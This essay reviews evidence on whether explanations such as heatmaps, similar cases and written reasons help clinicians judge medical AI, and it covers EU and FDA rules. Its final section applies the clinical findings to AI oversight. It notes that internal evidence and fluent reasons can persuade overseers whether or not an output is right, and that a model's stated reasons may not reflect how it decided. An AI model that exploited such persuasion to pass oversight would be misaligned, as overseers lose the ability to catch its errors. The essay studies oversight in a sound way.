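Babic and colleagues describe explainable AI as a second, simpler algorithm that imitates the original model. Developers train it on that model's predictions, not on patients' actual diagnoses, and use it to produce the explanation. It can't be a perfect imitation, because then nobody would need the original.

Suppose a simple model is used to explain the original model and gives the same answer on 95 of 100 X-rays. On the other five, it explains an answer the original never gave. Even on the 95, it may reach the answer in a different way. Babic and colleagues conclude that the reasons offered may have no causal connection with the original model's prediction.

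This describes LIME but not every heatmap. Grad-CAM works from the network's own values and gradients instead of training a second model, so its maps are causally connected to the prediction, though they leave a lot out. Some methods have also done much better than others in tests of faithfulness.

Babic and colleagues also want explanations to be robust, meaning that nearly identical images should get nearly identical explanations. If changing a few pixels moved the highlighted area to the other lung, a doctor would be right to doubt the software. However, if those pixels also changed how the model reached its answer, a faithful heatmap should move, and a more stable one would hide a fault in the model.

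The claim that maps may be unfaithful is therefore truer of some methods than others, and developers can make maps more faithful. But Ghassemi and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that claim. Even a perfectly faithful map of the pneumonia model would cover the haze and the texture with the same patch, so a clinician couldn't tell from the map which one the model had used.

### How much a single map can justify

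The obvious reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that a clinician can use a heatmap to reject the AI's advice even if she can't use it to confirm that advice. If the heatmap highlights the patient's shoulder, she has a reason to ignore the flag for pneumonia.

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows how far this reply works. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that come with a plausible map, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that do. The chance that an answer with a plausible map is right is

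$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

Suppose the model is right 88% of the time. The table compares two heatmaps. One looks nearly as plausible when the model is wrong as when it is right, and the other is much more informative.

| Plausible on right answers | Plausible on wrong answers | Chance the answer is right, given a plausible map | Chance the answer is right, given an implausible map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
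| 90% | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| 98% | 70% | 91% | 33% |

With the more informative map, an implausible patch is an excellent reason to reject the answer, while a plausible one adds only three percentage points of confidence. If an implausible patch lowers confidence, a plausible one must raise it, because the average over all the maps is still 88%. So it isn't quite true that a map never justifies any trust. But the increase is so small that a clinician who felt much more confident after seeing a well-placed patch would be making a mistake.

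The first row better describes the heatmaps from the chest X-ray classifiers that Chapagai and colleagues tested, since the plausibility of a map did little to separate correct flags from false alarms. Misplaced maps on correct answers are also common for some findings, such as tubes and pacemakers. A radiologist who rejected the flag every time the heatmap missed the device would mostly be rejecting correct flags.

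### Testing in place of explaining

If heatmaps can't show clinicians when to trust an AI, clinicians need other evidence. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, which means testing how often the model is right on patients whose data weren't used to build it. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask a broader question: "how does it perform in the hands of its intended users?" They favour well-designed clinical trials, at least for the riskier devices. In 2021, most AI devices on the US market had arrived through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show, usually without a trial, that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

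Critics of AI explanations compare medical AI to drugs. Many doctors couldn't describe the trial that led to a drug's approval, but they can reasonably prescribe it because they know that the regulator approved it and that other experts have examined it. Doctors have often used treatments before anyone could explain how they worked, and the justification was evidence that they did. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood.

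The comparison with drugs also suggests how regulators should limit AI products. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and they could approve a model for particular tasks, patients and types of scanner. A model validated for detecting pneumothorax in adults should not be trusted on newborns until it has been tested on them.

However, a good average result can hide failures on unusual patients. Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 X-rays, 20 of them from patients with a rare chest deformity. The model is right on 940 of the 980 ordinary X-rays and 10 of the 20 unusual ones, so its overall accuracy is 95%. If it had been right on 19 of the 20, its overall accuracy would have been 95.9%. The difference is too small for anyone to notice from the overall figure that the model is useless for these patients. Reporting the 20 cases separately would help, but with so few, the model's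 true accuracy on such patients could plausibly be between 27% and 73%. A radiologist who sees one of these patients would like evidence about that patient, and a heatmap at least appears to provide it.

The objection is a good one, but it supports using heatmaps only if they look different when the model fails on an unusual patient. In the tests by Chapagai and colleagues, the model's confidence was a better warning sign than its heatmap. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users request the AI's output for altered inputs, as another source of evidence about single cases. A radiologist could, for example, cover a chest drain in the image and see whether the score for pneumothorax fell. Doctors already use a similar computer aid with parents who face an extremely premature birth, to show how the uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation.

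A more practical problem is that most of the recommended testing has not been done, as the small number of registered trials shows. A hospital that wanted to ignore heatmaps and rely on validation instead would find little validation of the recommended kind.

Explanations can also be tested. A heatmap is part of the product, so a trial can compare the product with and without it. If clinicians made better decisions with the heatmap, a hospital would have a good reason to display it, even if it gave them only ersatz understanding. By this standard, the case against heatmaps rests more on the small and uncertain gains in reader studies than on the philosophical distinction between showing where a model looked and explaining why it reached its conclusion.

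### Reasons owed to patients

Patients want more from a doctor than accuracy. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* examines the need for explainability against four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Autonomy is the hardest to satisfy with validation alone. A woman deciding whether to have a biopsy may want to know why her doctor recommends it, and hearing only that the software is usually right would not give her any reasons to discuss.

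*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* says that doctors may be legally liable for decisions they make with AI. It argues that a doctor should be able to work out which factors were crucial to the output, in order to evaluate it and have a useful conversation with the patient. It finds all current approaches to explanation somewhat unsatisfactory.

Ghassemi and colleagues could accept all of this and still reject heatmaps. If the doctor can see a suspicious mass herself, the mass is the reason for the biopsy, and she can show it to the patient without mentioning the model. If she can't see anything and is relying on the AI, a coloured patch doesn't show what is wrong. Presenting it as the reason would mislead the patient if the model had used something else under the patch. The honest explanation is then like the one for an abnormal blood test, where the doctor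 says how many of every 100 women with that result turn out to have cancer.

An explanation of the model also may not be what patients need. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. A patient might care less about which pixels mattered than about whether the AI was tested on people like her, or whether a doctor checked its answer.

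Babic and colleagues make a similar argument about accountability after a mistake. An explanation that only approximates the model can mislead an investigator about what went wrong and who was responsible, although people often assume that explanations make this easier to find out. Many products also combine several models, such as one that rejects poor images and another that classifies the rest, so the investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

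Critics who argue that explanations give false reassurance make an exception for researchers who use approximate explanations to generate hypotheses and then test them. The discoveries that pneumonia models detected hospital markers and that sun damage helps identify actinic keratoses both fit this exception, because the researchers in each case then gathered other evidence.

### Models that are interpretable from the start

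Another response accepts the criticism of heatmaps and attributes the problem to opaque models. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and build models that people can understand directly. In an interpretable model, the calculation that produces the answer is also the explanation, so the explanation always matches the calculation.

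A simple version for pneumothorax might add two points for a visible lung edge and one for the absence of lung markings beyond it, subtract two if the line continues outside the chest, as a skin fold would, and raise a flag at two points or more. A radiologist who saw that the line continued past the ribs could recalculate the score and find it too low for a flag. Reviewers could also examine the rule before the hospital used it on patients, which Babic and colleagues consider a major advantage over explanations produced for one patient at a time.

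The best-known case for transparent models concerns pneumonia. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients would die of it, and the network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than the others. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept their death rate low. Using the network to decide who could safely go home would have endangered these patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate but transparent model in which they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

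Defenders of opaque models reply that the network's prediction was correct, because asthmatic patients were less likely to die given the care that hospitals normally provided. The mistake would have been to use the prediction to decide who needed that care, a question that the data could not answer and that proper validation would not have covered.

The logic of this reply is sound, but validation would have caught less than it implies. A standard test on other patients' records would have confirmed that asthmatics had a lower death rate, so the network would have passed. Validation could have revealed the danger only through a trial in which the network influenced admissions, and patients might have died during it. Reading the rule first was easier and safer than running such a trial.

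This approach is much harder with medical images. A patient's record contains ready-made items such as "asthma", whereas an X-ray contains only pixels, and the brightness of one pixel means nothing on its own. Babic and colleagues think that requiring interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning and whatever accuracy it adds. That may be too pessimistic, since the first melanoma system by Chanda and colleagues, which applied a simple rule to the features its network detected, was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier. The system was only half interpretable, because a dermatologist could check for a feature herself but nobody could follow how the network decided that it was present.

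Even if an interpretable model is less accurate, clinicians might make better decisions with it. Suppose an opaque model is right 92% of the time, and clinicians using it reach the correct diagnosis in 93% of cases when it is right and 25% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is

$$0.92\times 0.93+0.08\times 0.25\approx 87.6\%.$$

Suppose an interpretable model is right only 88% of the time, and clinicians do equally well when it is right. To match the 87.6%, they would have to be correct in about 48% of the cases in which it was wrong, which would make them almost twice as good at rejecting wrong advice. This is possible, but no experiment on medical images has shown an improvement of that size from interpretable models, so the argument remains a hypothesis.

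Babic and colleagues accept that fairness sometimes justifies giving up some accuracy. If a model's predictions about kidney damage decided which patients received scarce dialysis machines, the patients would be entitled to know the rule in advance, because the decision would be about fairness as well as medicine. For detecting abnormal heart rhythms, they would choose the more accurate model.

Supporters of explainable AI have moved closer to the critics' position. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, the introduction to a collection of 15 papers, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) acknowledge that an explanation can be persuasive and still provide little evidence that the prediction is reliable. They ask what an explanation must enable a clinician or patient to understand and do, a question that a reader study can help answer.

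### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and two of its articles bear directly on heatmaps. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret their output and use it properly. Article 14 requires human oversight.

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as something to take into account when interpreting output. A heatmap could be such a tool, but Article 14 doesn't require one, and a manufacturer could try to meet the same requirement with training, clear accuracy figures or a better display of the model's confidence.

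*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and transparency. The Act therefore relies on people to catch some of what testing has missed. In most experiments where the AI gave wrong advice, clinicians were poor at catching the errors, with or without a heatmap.

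The requirement on automation bias is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns awareness, and a radiologist who knows about the bias can still accept a wrong answer. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the requirement is hard to enforce and argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and does too little about how design and context cause the bias. For example, a manufacturer can warn radiologists against relying too much on its product but can't control how many scans the hospital expects them to read in an hour.

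These rules don't yet apply to medical devices. The original Act would have applied in full by 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. According to the law firm CMS, the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a regulated product such as a medical device, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems.

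Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the political agreement of May 2026 kept medical devices in the AI Act's high-risk category. Some manufacturers had hoped they might be left out because European device law already regulates them. The category covers AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an independent assessment of the product. The new regulation allows the European Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, so the exact duties on oversight and transparency could change before 2028.

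### The FDA and independent review

US law comes closer to making explanation a legal test, but the test doesn't affect image-reading software. Since 2016, the legal definition of a medical device has excluded some programs that support clinical decisions, so they don't need FDA review. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets this exemption.

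Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain the four conditions a program must meet. It must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. It must work with the kind of medical information doctors normally discuss. It must support a professional's decision without replacing her judgement. It must also let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

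Software that classifies X-rays fails the first condition, so it counts as a device however well its output is explained. Faruq and Deoras give the example of a program that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a recommended diagnosis for her to revise. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements for that program, but will regulate it if it also analyses the image to produce the findings. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute says that, for this reason, he doesn't expect the guidance to have much effect on traditional radiology AI.

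The condition on independent review still shows what the FDA thinks a clinician needs in order to judge advice. The agency recommends that the software or its labelling describe, in plain language, how the algorithm was developed, what data were used and how it performed in clinical validation studies. The output should also include relevant information about the patient and what is known and unknown. The agency warns against overloading the user and doesn't ask for a map of what the model used. Its recommendations are closer to Ghassemi and colleagues' position than to the idea that a clinician should check each answer against a heatmap.

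The FDA also considers how much time the clinician has. Faruq and Deoras warn that automation bias grows in urgent situations, because the user can't adequately consider other information. The FDA may treat a program leniently if it recommends care for patients with long-standing back pain, but not if it recommends care for patients with back injuries from an accident. By this reasoning, even a faithful heatmap would offer limited protection on an emergency X-ray, since the doctor may have no time to study it.

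In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the FDA acknowledges that many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may not correspond to any plausible biological mechanism. It lists heatmaps among the displays that users may be able to switch on or off, and recommends that manufacturers describe how such settings could affect users' decisions. A manufacturer could base that description on its own expectations, but to test them it would have to give clinicians the same AI answers with the heatmap on and off.

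## Other ways of showing the evidence

The poor record of heatmaps could mean that no kind of explanation helps clinicians much, or only that heatmaps don't. A heatmap shows a doctor where to look but not what the AI found there. Other displays show similar cases, arguments for two opposing diagnoses, named medical findings or written reasons. Researchers have also tried changing when doctors see the AI's advice. Few of these experiments included a group that saw the AI's answer alone, and even fewer included one that saw a heatmap.

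### Similar cases

Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, tested a system that shows similar cases without giving a diagnosis of its own. Sixteen orthopaedists, six of them residents, looked for vertebral fractures in 18 X-rays. The doctor first recorded an answer. The software then searched a collection of X-rays with known diagnoses and showed the two closest matches that agreed with the doctor and the closest one that didn't. A doctor who had answered "fracture" saw two fractured spines and one without a fracture. She could then compare them with her patient's X-ray and change her answer.

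Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53), although Ud Din and colleagues report it as a significant improvement. The test behind that p-value treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different doctors. A test that uses only the changed answers suits the design better, but the improvement still isn't significant. The doctors corrected 11 wrong answers and changed 5 right answers to wrong ones, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

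The study compared the doctors' answers with their own unaided answers, so a second look at the X-ray could also explain the six extra correct diagnoses. No resident became more accurate, yet the residents rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did. Cabitza and colleagues point out that explanations usually have small effects once these are separated from the effect of the AI's answer. They cite an experiment in which attribution maps had a standardised effect of 0.08, compared with 0.05 for similar cases in their own study. The two experiments differ too much for a fair comparison, but these figures give no reason to think that similar cases work better than attribution maps.

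Software can also create the comparison case, called a counterfactual explanation, by altering the patient's image as little as possible until the AI's answer changes. The difference between the two images suggests what the answer depended on. Mertes and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactuals or heatmaps from one of two attribution methods. Ud Din and colleagues consider this study the strongest evidence for example-based explanations, and report that people understood the counterfactuals better, trusted them more and found them more satisfying. It is one of the few direct comparisons with heatmaps, but the participants weren't medical experts and may have liked the counterfactuals because they showed what disease looks like, which a radiologist already knows.

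### Arguments on both sides

An AI can also present evidence for both possible diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, call this "Judicial AI", because the doctor hears both sides as a judge does. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists diagnosed 18 difficult X-rays of the spine. After deciding alone, they saw two heatmaps (activation maps), one showing evidence for a fracture and the other evidence against it, and could revise their answers. A standard Grad-CAM map leaves out the evidence against a fracture.

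The experienced participants became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), while the less experienced ones benefited less. The paper reports an increase in accuracy of 0.24, or 24 percentage points if accuracy was measured from 0 to 1. If that figure is for the experienced participants on complex cases, the p-value implies that the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 50 points. The comparison was again with the participants' own unaided answers, and nobody saw the AI's verdict alone or with an ordinary heatmap.

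These two experiments on spinal X-rays are the only studies Ud Din and colleagues found in which explanations clearly made wrong AI output less dangerous. But neither system recommended a diagnosis, so the doctors had no wrong recommendation to reject. The output could still mislead them, as it did for five answers in the first experiment. The physicians using ChestAId faced a different test when it labelled a pneumothorax as pneumonia, because they had to reject a wrong diagnosis.

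Withholding the verdict can also deprive the doctor of useful information. If an AI is right nine times out of ten but presents both sides with equal force, the doctor doesn't learn its conclusion, which is the most useful information it could have given her. One argument may also be less accurate than the other. Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, explains that the justifications in this protocol are built to persuade and are "not necessarily factual".

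### Named medical findings

Researchers outside dermatology have also built models that explain a diagnosis through named findings, as the melanoma systems by Chanda and colleagues did.

Ud Din and colleagues' strongest argument for this approach comes from prostate MRI, where researchers have tested both kinds of explanation on radiologists. Attribution maps did badly in the two studies by Gulum's group. Hamm and colleagues (2023) instead gave seven readers an interactive model whose explanations used named findings. The readers understood and trusted it, and they scored lesions more accurately on PI-RADS, the standard scale for rating how suspicious a lesion looks on prostate MRI.

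The contrast is suggestive, but the studies used different AI models as well as different explanations, so Hamm's readers may have done better because their AI was better. The review's conclusion also doesn't show that the named findings added anything to the AI's answer, because it may be based on a comparison with unaided reading. Hamm's study had only seven readers, which puts it at high risk of bias under the review's rule.

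Bashir and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger evaluation at six hospitals, where 46 clinicians used AI that assessed ultrasound scans of fetal growth. The AI's explanations covered image quality and anatomical landmarks, the structures that a usable scan has to show. Clinicians can act on these explanations immediately, for example by moving the probe and taking another image when a landmark is missing. The clinicians judged the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases.

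This is a good result for acceptance, but clinicians have also given high ratings to heatmaps that didn't improve their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues classify the study as evidence on understanding and usefulness, not diagnostic decisions, so it can't show that named findings prevented errors clinicians would have made with only the AI's answer or a heatmap.

A smaller study suggests that alternatives to heatmaps may also mislead clinicians. Gallée and colleagues (2024) gave six clinicians scores for named attributes, along with prototypes, the typical examples a model compares a new image with. The clinicians became more confident in the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. Their accuracy improved when the model was right and fell when it was wrong, as researchers fear happens with heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this study under attribution methods, although they class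 prototypes as example-based in their own table. Moving the study to the example-based group would make the results for alternatives to heatmaps look less consistently good.

### Written reasons

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations, which most of these studies did not do. The researchers asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge an AI's findings on chest X-rays. Each participant read 20 X-rays with the AI's answer alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions and told participants that each one used a different AI, so that distrust would be less likely to carry over from one condition to the next.

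The text made participants rely on the AI too much. Adding the heatmap reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful of the explanations.

The text was so persuasive partly because of how the software produced it. The model chose a finding first and then wrote a sentence to fit it, in a style learned from real radiology reports. It therefore wrote fluent medical prose for wrong findings as well as right ones. If it wrongly chose pneumonia, for example, it wrote what a radiologist would write about pneumonia.

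Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, from 1 to 7. An explanation can score well even when the diagnosis is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a hazy area at the base of the left lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. Such explanations misled participants into agreeing with the AI. Obvious errors in an explanation helped participants notice when the AI was wrong, but a poor explanation could also lead them to reject a correct answer.

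Explanations help most when right answers come with good reasons and wrong answers come with visibly bad ones. As models get better at writing, their wrong answers may no longer contain the visible mistakes that make them easy to spot. The experiment can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose cases to cover every level of explanation quality and to make the AI wrong 30% of the time.

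The map may have helped by giving participants something to check the text against. If the text mentions the left lung and the colours lie over the right, one of them must be wrong. The map may instead have made participants more doubtful of everything, but this fits less well with the combination being the most useful overall, since general doubt would also have led them to reject correct findings.

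A study of skin images in *Nature Medicine* also compared written explanations with the AI's answer alone. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that primary care physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with the explanations and by 25.8% with the answer alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the answer alone.

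### Step-by-step reasons and lists of diagnoses

The most favourable result for written reasons comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and had everyone diagnose the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, each in a different format. One group saw a brief answer, another saw step-by-step reasons for one diagnosis, and the third saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each.

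Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer (p = 0.04). The 7.2-point difference is the added effect of the explanation. It is larger than most results for heatmaps, although no group in this study saw a heatmap.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasons helped radiologists recognise the AI's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists adopted the AI's diagnosis don't support this when the reasons are compared with the brief answer. The ranges below reflect whether the explanation was correct.

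| What the radiologists saw | AI's own accuracy | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five diagnoses (first one counts) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Compared with a brief answer, step-by-step reasons made radiologists somewhat more willing to follow correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. The AI also made fewer mistakes when it had to reason step by step. If radiologists are right 90% of the time when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong, five more correct AI answers in every 100 would add three percentage points to their accuracy. That would be almost half of the 7.2-point gain, regardless of how the reasons affected their judgement.

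The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. A model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct still showed a benefit from the step-by-step reasons. But when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasons had no significant effect. Accuracy on those cases was 89.6% with the brief answer, 94.0% with the reasons and 95.8% with the list. The second check left out the cases where the formats differed most, so it could have hidden a real benefit.

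When the AI was wrong, the lists did the most harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so radiologists stop looking for one that isn't on it. The step-by-step reasons were nearly as long (189 words on average, compared with 209 for the lists), so length can't explain the difference. However, the figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format, and the AI didn't get the same cases wrong in every format, so the lists may have been wrong on cases where the wrong answer was unusually tempting.

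Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge research that found a model's written reasons don't always reflect how it reached its decision, so the model may not have followed the steps it gives, even when they are convincing.

### Reading the image first

A hospital could keep the display as it is and require doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. A doctor who has already made her own diagnosis should be less likely to adopt the AI's errors, but she may also be less likely to accept its correct advice. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 20 cases, and the AI is right on 15 of them. If she sees the advice first, she might choose the AI's answer 80% of the time. She would then get 12 of those 15 cases right, plus one of the other five, or 13 in total. If recording her own diagnosis first cuts this to 40%, she would get 6 of the 15 right and 3 of the 5, or 9 in total. She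 would catch three of the AI's errors instead of one, but make four more mistakes overall.

Reading the image before seeing the AI's advice improves a clinician's accuracy only if it makes her resist wrong advice much more than right advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), among others, have studied how the order of human and AI decisions affects performance. In other research on diagnostic software, which Spitzer and colleagues cite, suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis but had little effect when they saw them afterwards.

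The Milan mammography experiment, which mainly studied other biases, showed radiologists the AI's advice either before or after they made a decision. Without heatmaps, they ended up agreeing with wrong recommendations in about a third of readings in either order, so deciding first seems to have offered little protection. The figure for advice seen first includes errors they would have made without the AI, while the figure for deciding first counts only correct decisions they abandoned. The AI's real influence may therefore have been just as strong after they had decided. This comparison is rough because the two orders used different mammograms.

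Doctors may prefer to examine an image before seeing the AI's guidance. Li, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Annotator*, built a tool for eye scans that combines a heatmap, trained on where experts look, with a draft list of findings. Residents repeatedly asked for the guidance to appear only after their own first look, and to mark two or three precise spots instead of a diffuse patch. Eight residents made 40% more correct diagnoses per minute when they used both aids, and their accuracy, which was already high, didn't fall. The study supports using the tool to save time, but it didn't randomise residents to see the guidance early or late, so it can't show whether delaying it is better.

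### Comparing instead of looking

Ud Din and colleagues propose that similar cases and opposing arguments might work better than heatmaps because they make a clinician weigh one possibility against another, whereas she can look at a heatmap passively. That effort should make her less likely to accept a wrong answer just because it is on the screen.

The idea is plausible, and the results on opposing maps and on text combined with heatmaps are consistent with it. But the list of five diagnoses, the format in Spitzer's experiment that most openly encourages comparison, produced the most overreliance. This may be because GPT-4 ranked the list, so the first item worked as a recommendation, whereas the judicial protocol ranks nothing. If so, the important difference is the lack of a recommendation, and the comparison might add little.

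In both experiments on spinal X-rays, doctors also committed to an answer first. If few of them were misled, the reason could be the similar cases, the opposing maps, the lack of a verdict or having doctors answer first. The effects of these possible causes can't be separated with this design.

Clinicians can also ignore the comparisons a display offers. Tschandl's participants had similar images for every diagnosis and increasingly ignored them. At Johns Hopkins, physicians who had a comparison image were barely better at resisting wrong advice than those who had a box. In Bergomi and colleagues (2025), another study in the review, ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's predictions across all the explanation formats, including decision rules and scores for each feature.

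To test the idea, researchers would need to give all doctors the same AI answers and randomly vary whether they see no heatmap, a heatmap for the AI's diagnosis, or heatmaps for both diagnoses. Eye tracking could show whether the doctors who caught errors were the ones who had compared the two heatmaps.

Fregosi has planned an experiment in which at least 50 clinicians and medical students will diagnose ten written cases, five with a single recommendation and its explanation and five with two competing diagnoses. The competing diagnoses will come from one AI for some participants and from two AIs that disagree for others. The researchers will write all the advice and make the single recommendation wrong in one case out of five. Nobody will see a recommendation without an explanation, so the experiment can't measure what either format adds to a recommendation alone. Although her group designed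 the judicial protocol, Fregosi expects the single recommendation to produce more correct diagnoses, because it is less ambiguous and takes less effort to use.

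## What the clinical record implies for judging AI by its internals

AI safety researchers want people to be able to catch false or harmful outputs from models whose work is getting harder to check. One idea is to show these people evidence from inside the model, such as which internal features were active when it produced an answer. A radiologist with a heatmap is in a similar position, so the clinical experiments are useful evidence about how well this might work.

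### From amplified oversight to internal evidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so combining their judgements could catch more errors than either would alone. The paper uses the term "amplified oversight" for using AI to help people supervise AI.

In one test of dividing fact-checking between people and AI, paid raters and an AI fact-checker judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the average rater 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

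The researchers then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on the uncertain sentences. Seeing only its search results and quotations from websites raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and didn't lower it when the fact-checker was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when it was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

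None of this evidence came from inside the model. A rater can check a quotation against the sentence, much as a pathologist can check an outline against the cells under it. The result therefore supports showing people evidence they can check themselves. People usually can't check an attribution map this way.

Later work does use internals. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) gives an auditor readings from inside a model, and *Pando* (2026) tests whether such readings help predict what a model will do.

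This research draws on studies of explanations but on very little medical work. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal, Buçinca, Si and others in which explanations often failed to stop people from accepting wrong advice. Their only clinical reference is a 2023 study by Dvijotham and colleagues about when an AI should leave a diagnosis to a clinician. Shi and colleagues cite that study and much of the same work on explanations.

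### The analogy, part by part

| | In the clinic | In AI oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist | A radiologist, pathologist or dermatologist | A researcher or trained rater |
| Output | "Pneumothorax suspected" | A factual claim, a plan or a piece of code |
| Internal evidence | An attribution map | A probe's score or a list of active features |
| Ground truth | A CT scan, a biopsy or an expert panel | A verified answer, or a flaw the researchers planted |
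| Decision | Accept or reject the diagnosis | Approve, correct or block the output |

The clinical record is a good analogy for judging AI by its internals in several respects. The clinicians were qualified, and their profession has strong reasons to get diagnoses right. Researchers could usually measure the clinicians' errors against a reference standard. If specialists with years of training struggle to use evidence about a model's internals, overseers with less training probably will too.

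A radiologist is an expert on X-rays but not on the classifier, whereas an AI overseer might be an interpretability researcher who can read a model's internals but can't judge whether its answers about chemistry are right. Such an overseer might recognise a bad answer from the internals without knowing the right one.

The closest parallel is that evidence can persuade people whether or not the output is right. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* tested this. The auditor's reports cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence when they drew on internal evidence, compared with 3.87 when the evidence came only from the model's visible behaviour. When the researchers shuffled the internal evidence, which should have made much of it irrelevant, the reports still cited 9.65 pieces. This check resembles the one in which Adebayo's team randomised models to see whether heatmaps changed,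 except that it looked for a change in the auditor's use of the evidence and found hardly any.

In 53 of 60 cases, the reports' claims were also less well supported when the auditor had internal evidence. But the auditor had about 20 pieces of internal evidence and only about three of behavioural evidence, so the quantity may have caused some of the harm. A fairer comparison would match the two packages for length.

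### Citations and wrong advice

A preprint from August 2026 suggests the problem isn't specific to images. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

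Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers also looked separately at decisions where only the physician or only CORA had been right at first:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

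The difference in the bottom row is too large to plausibly be due to chance, even with only 48 decisions. But the citations may not have caused it. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have rated the passages more generously. Wrong answers that seemed well sourced may also have been more believable even without the citations. Nobody saw the answer without citations, so the study can't measure what the citations added.

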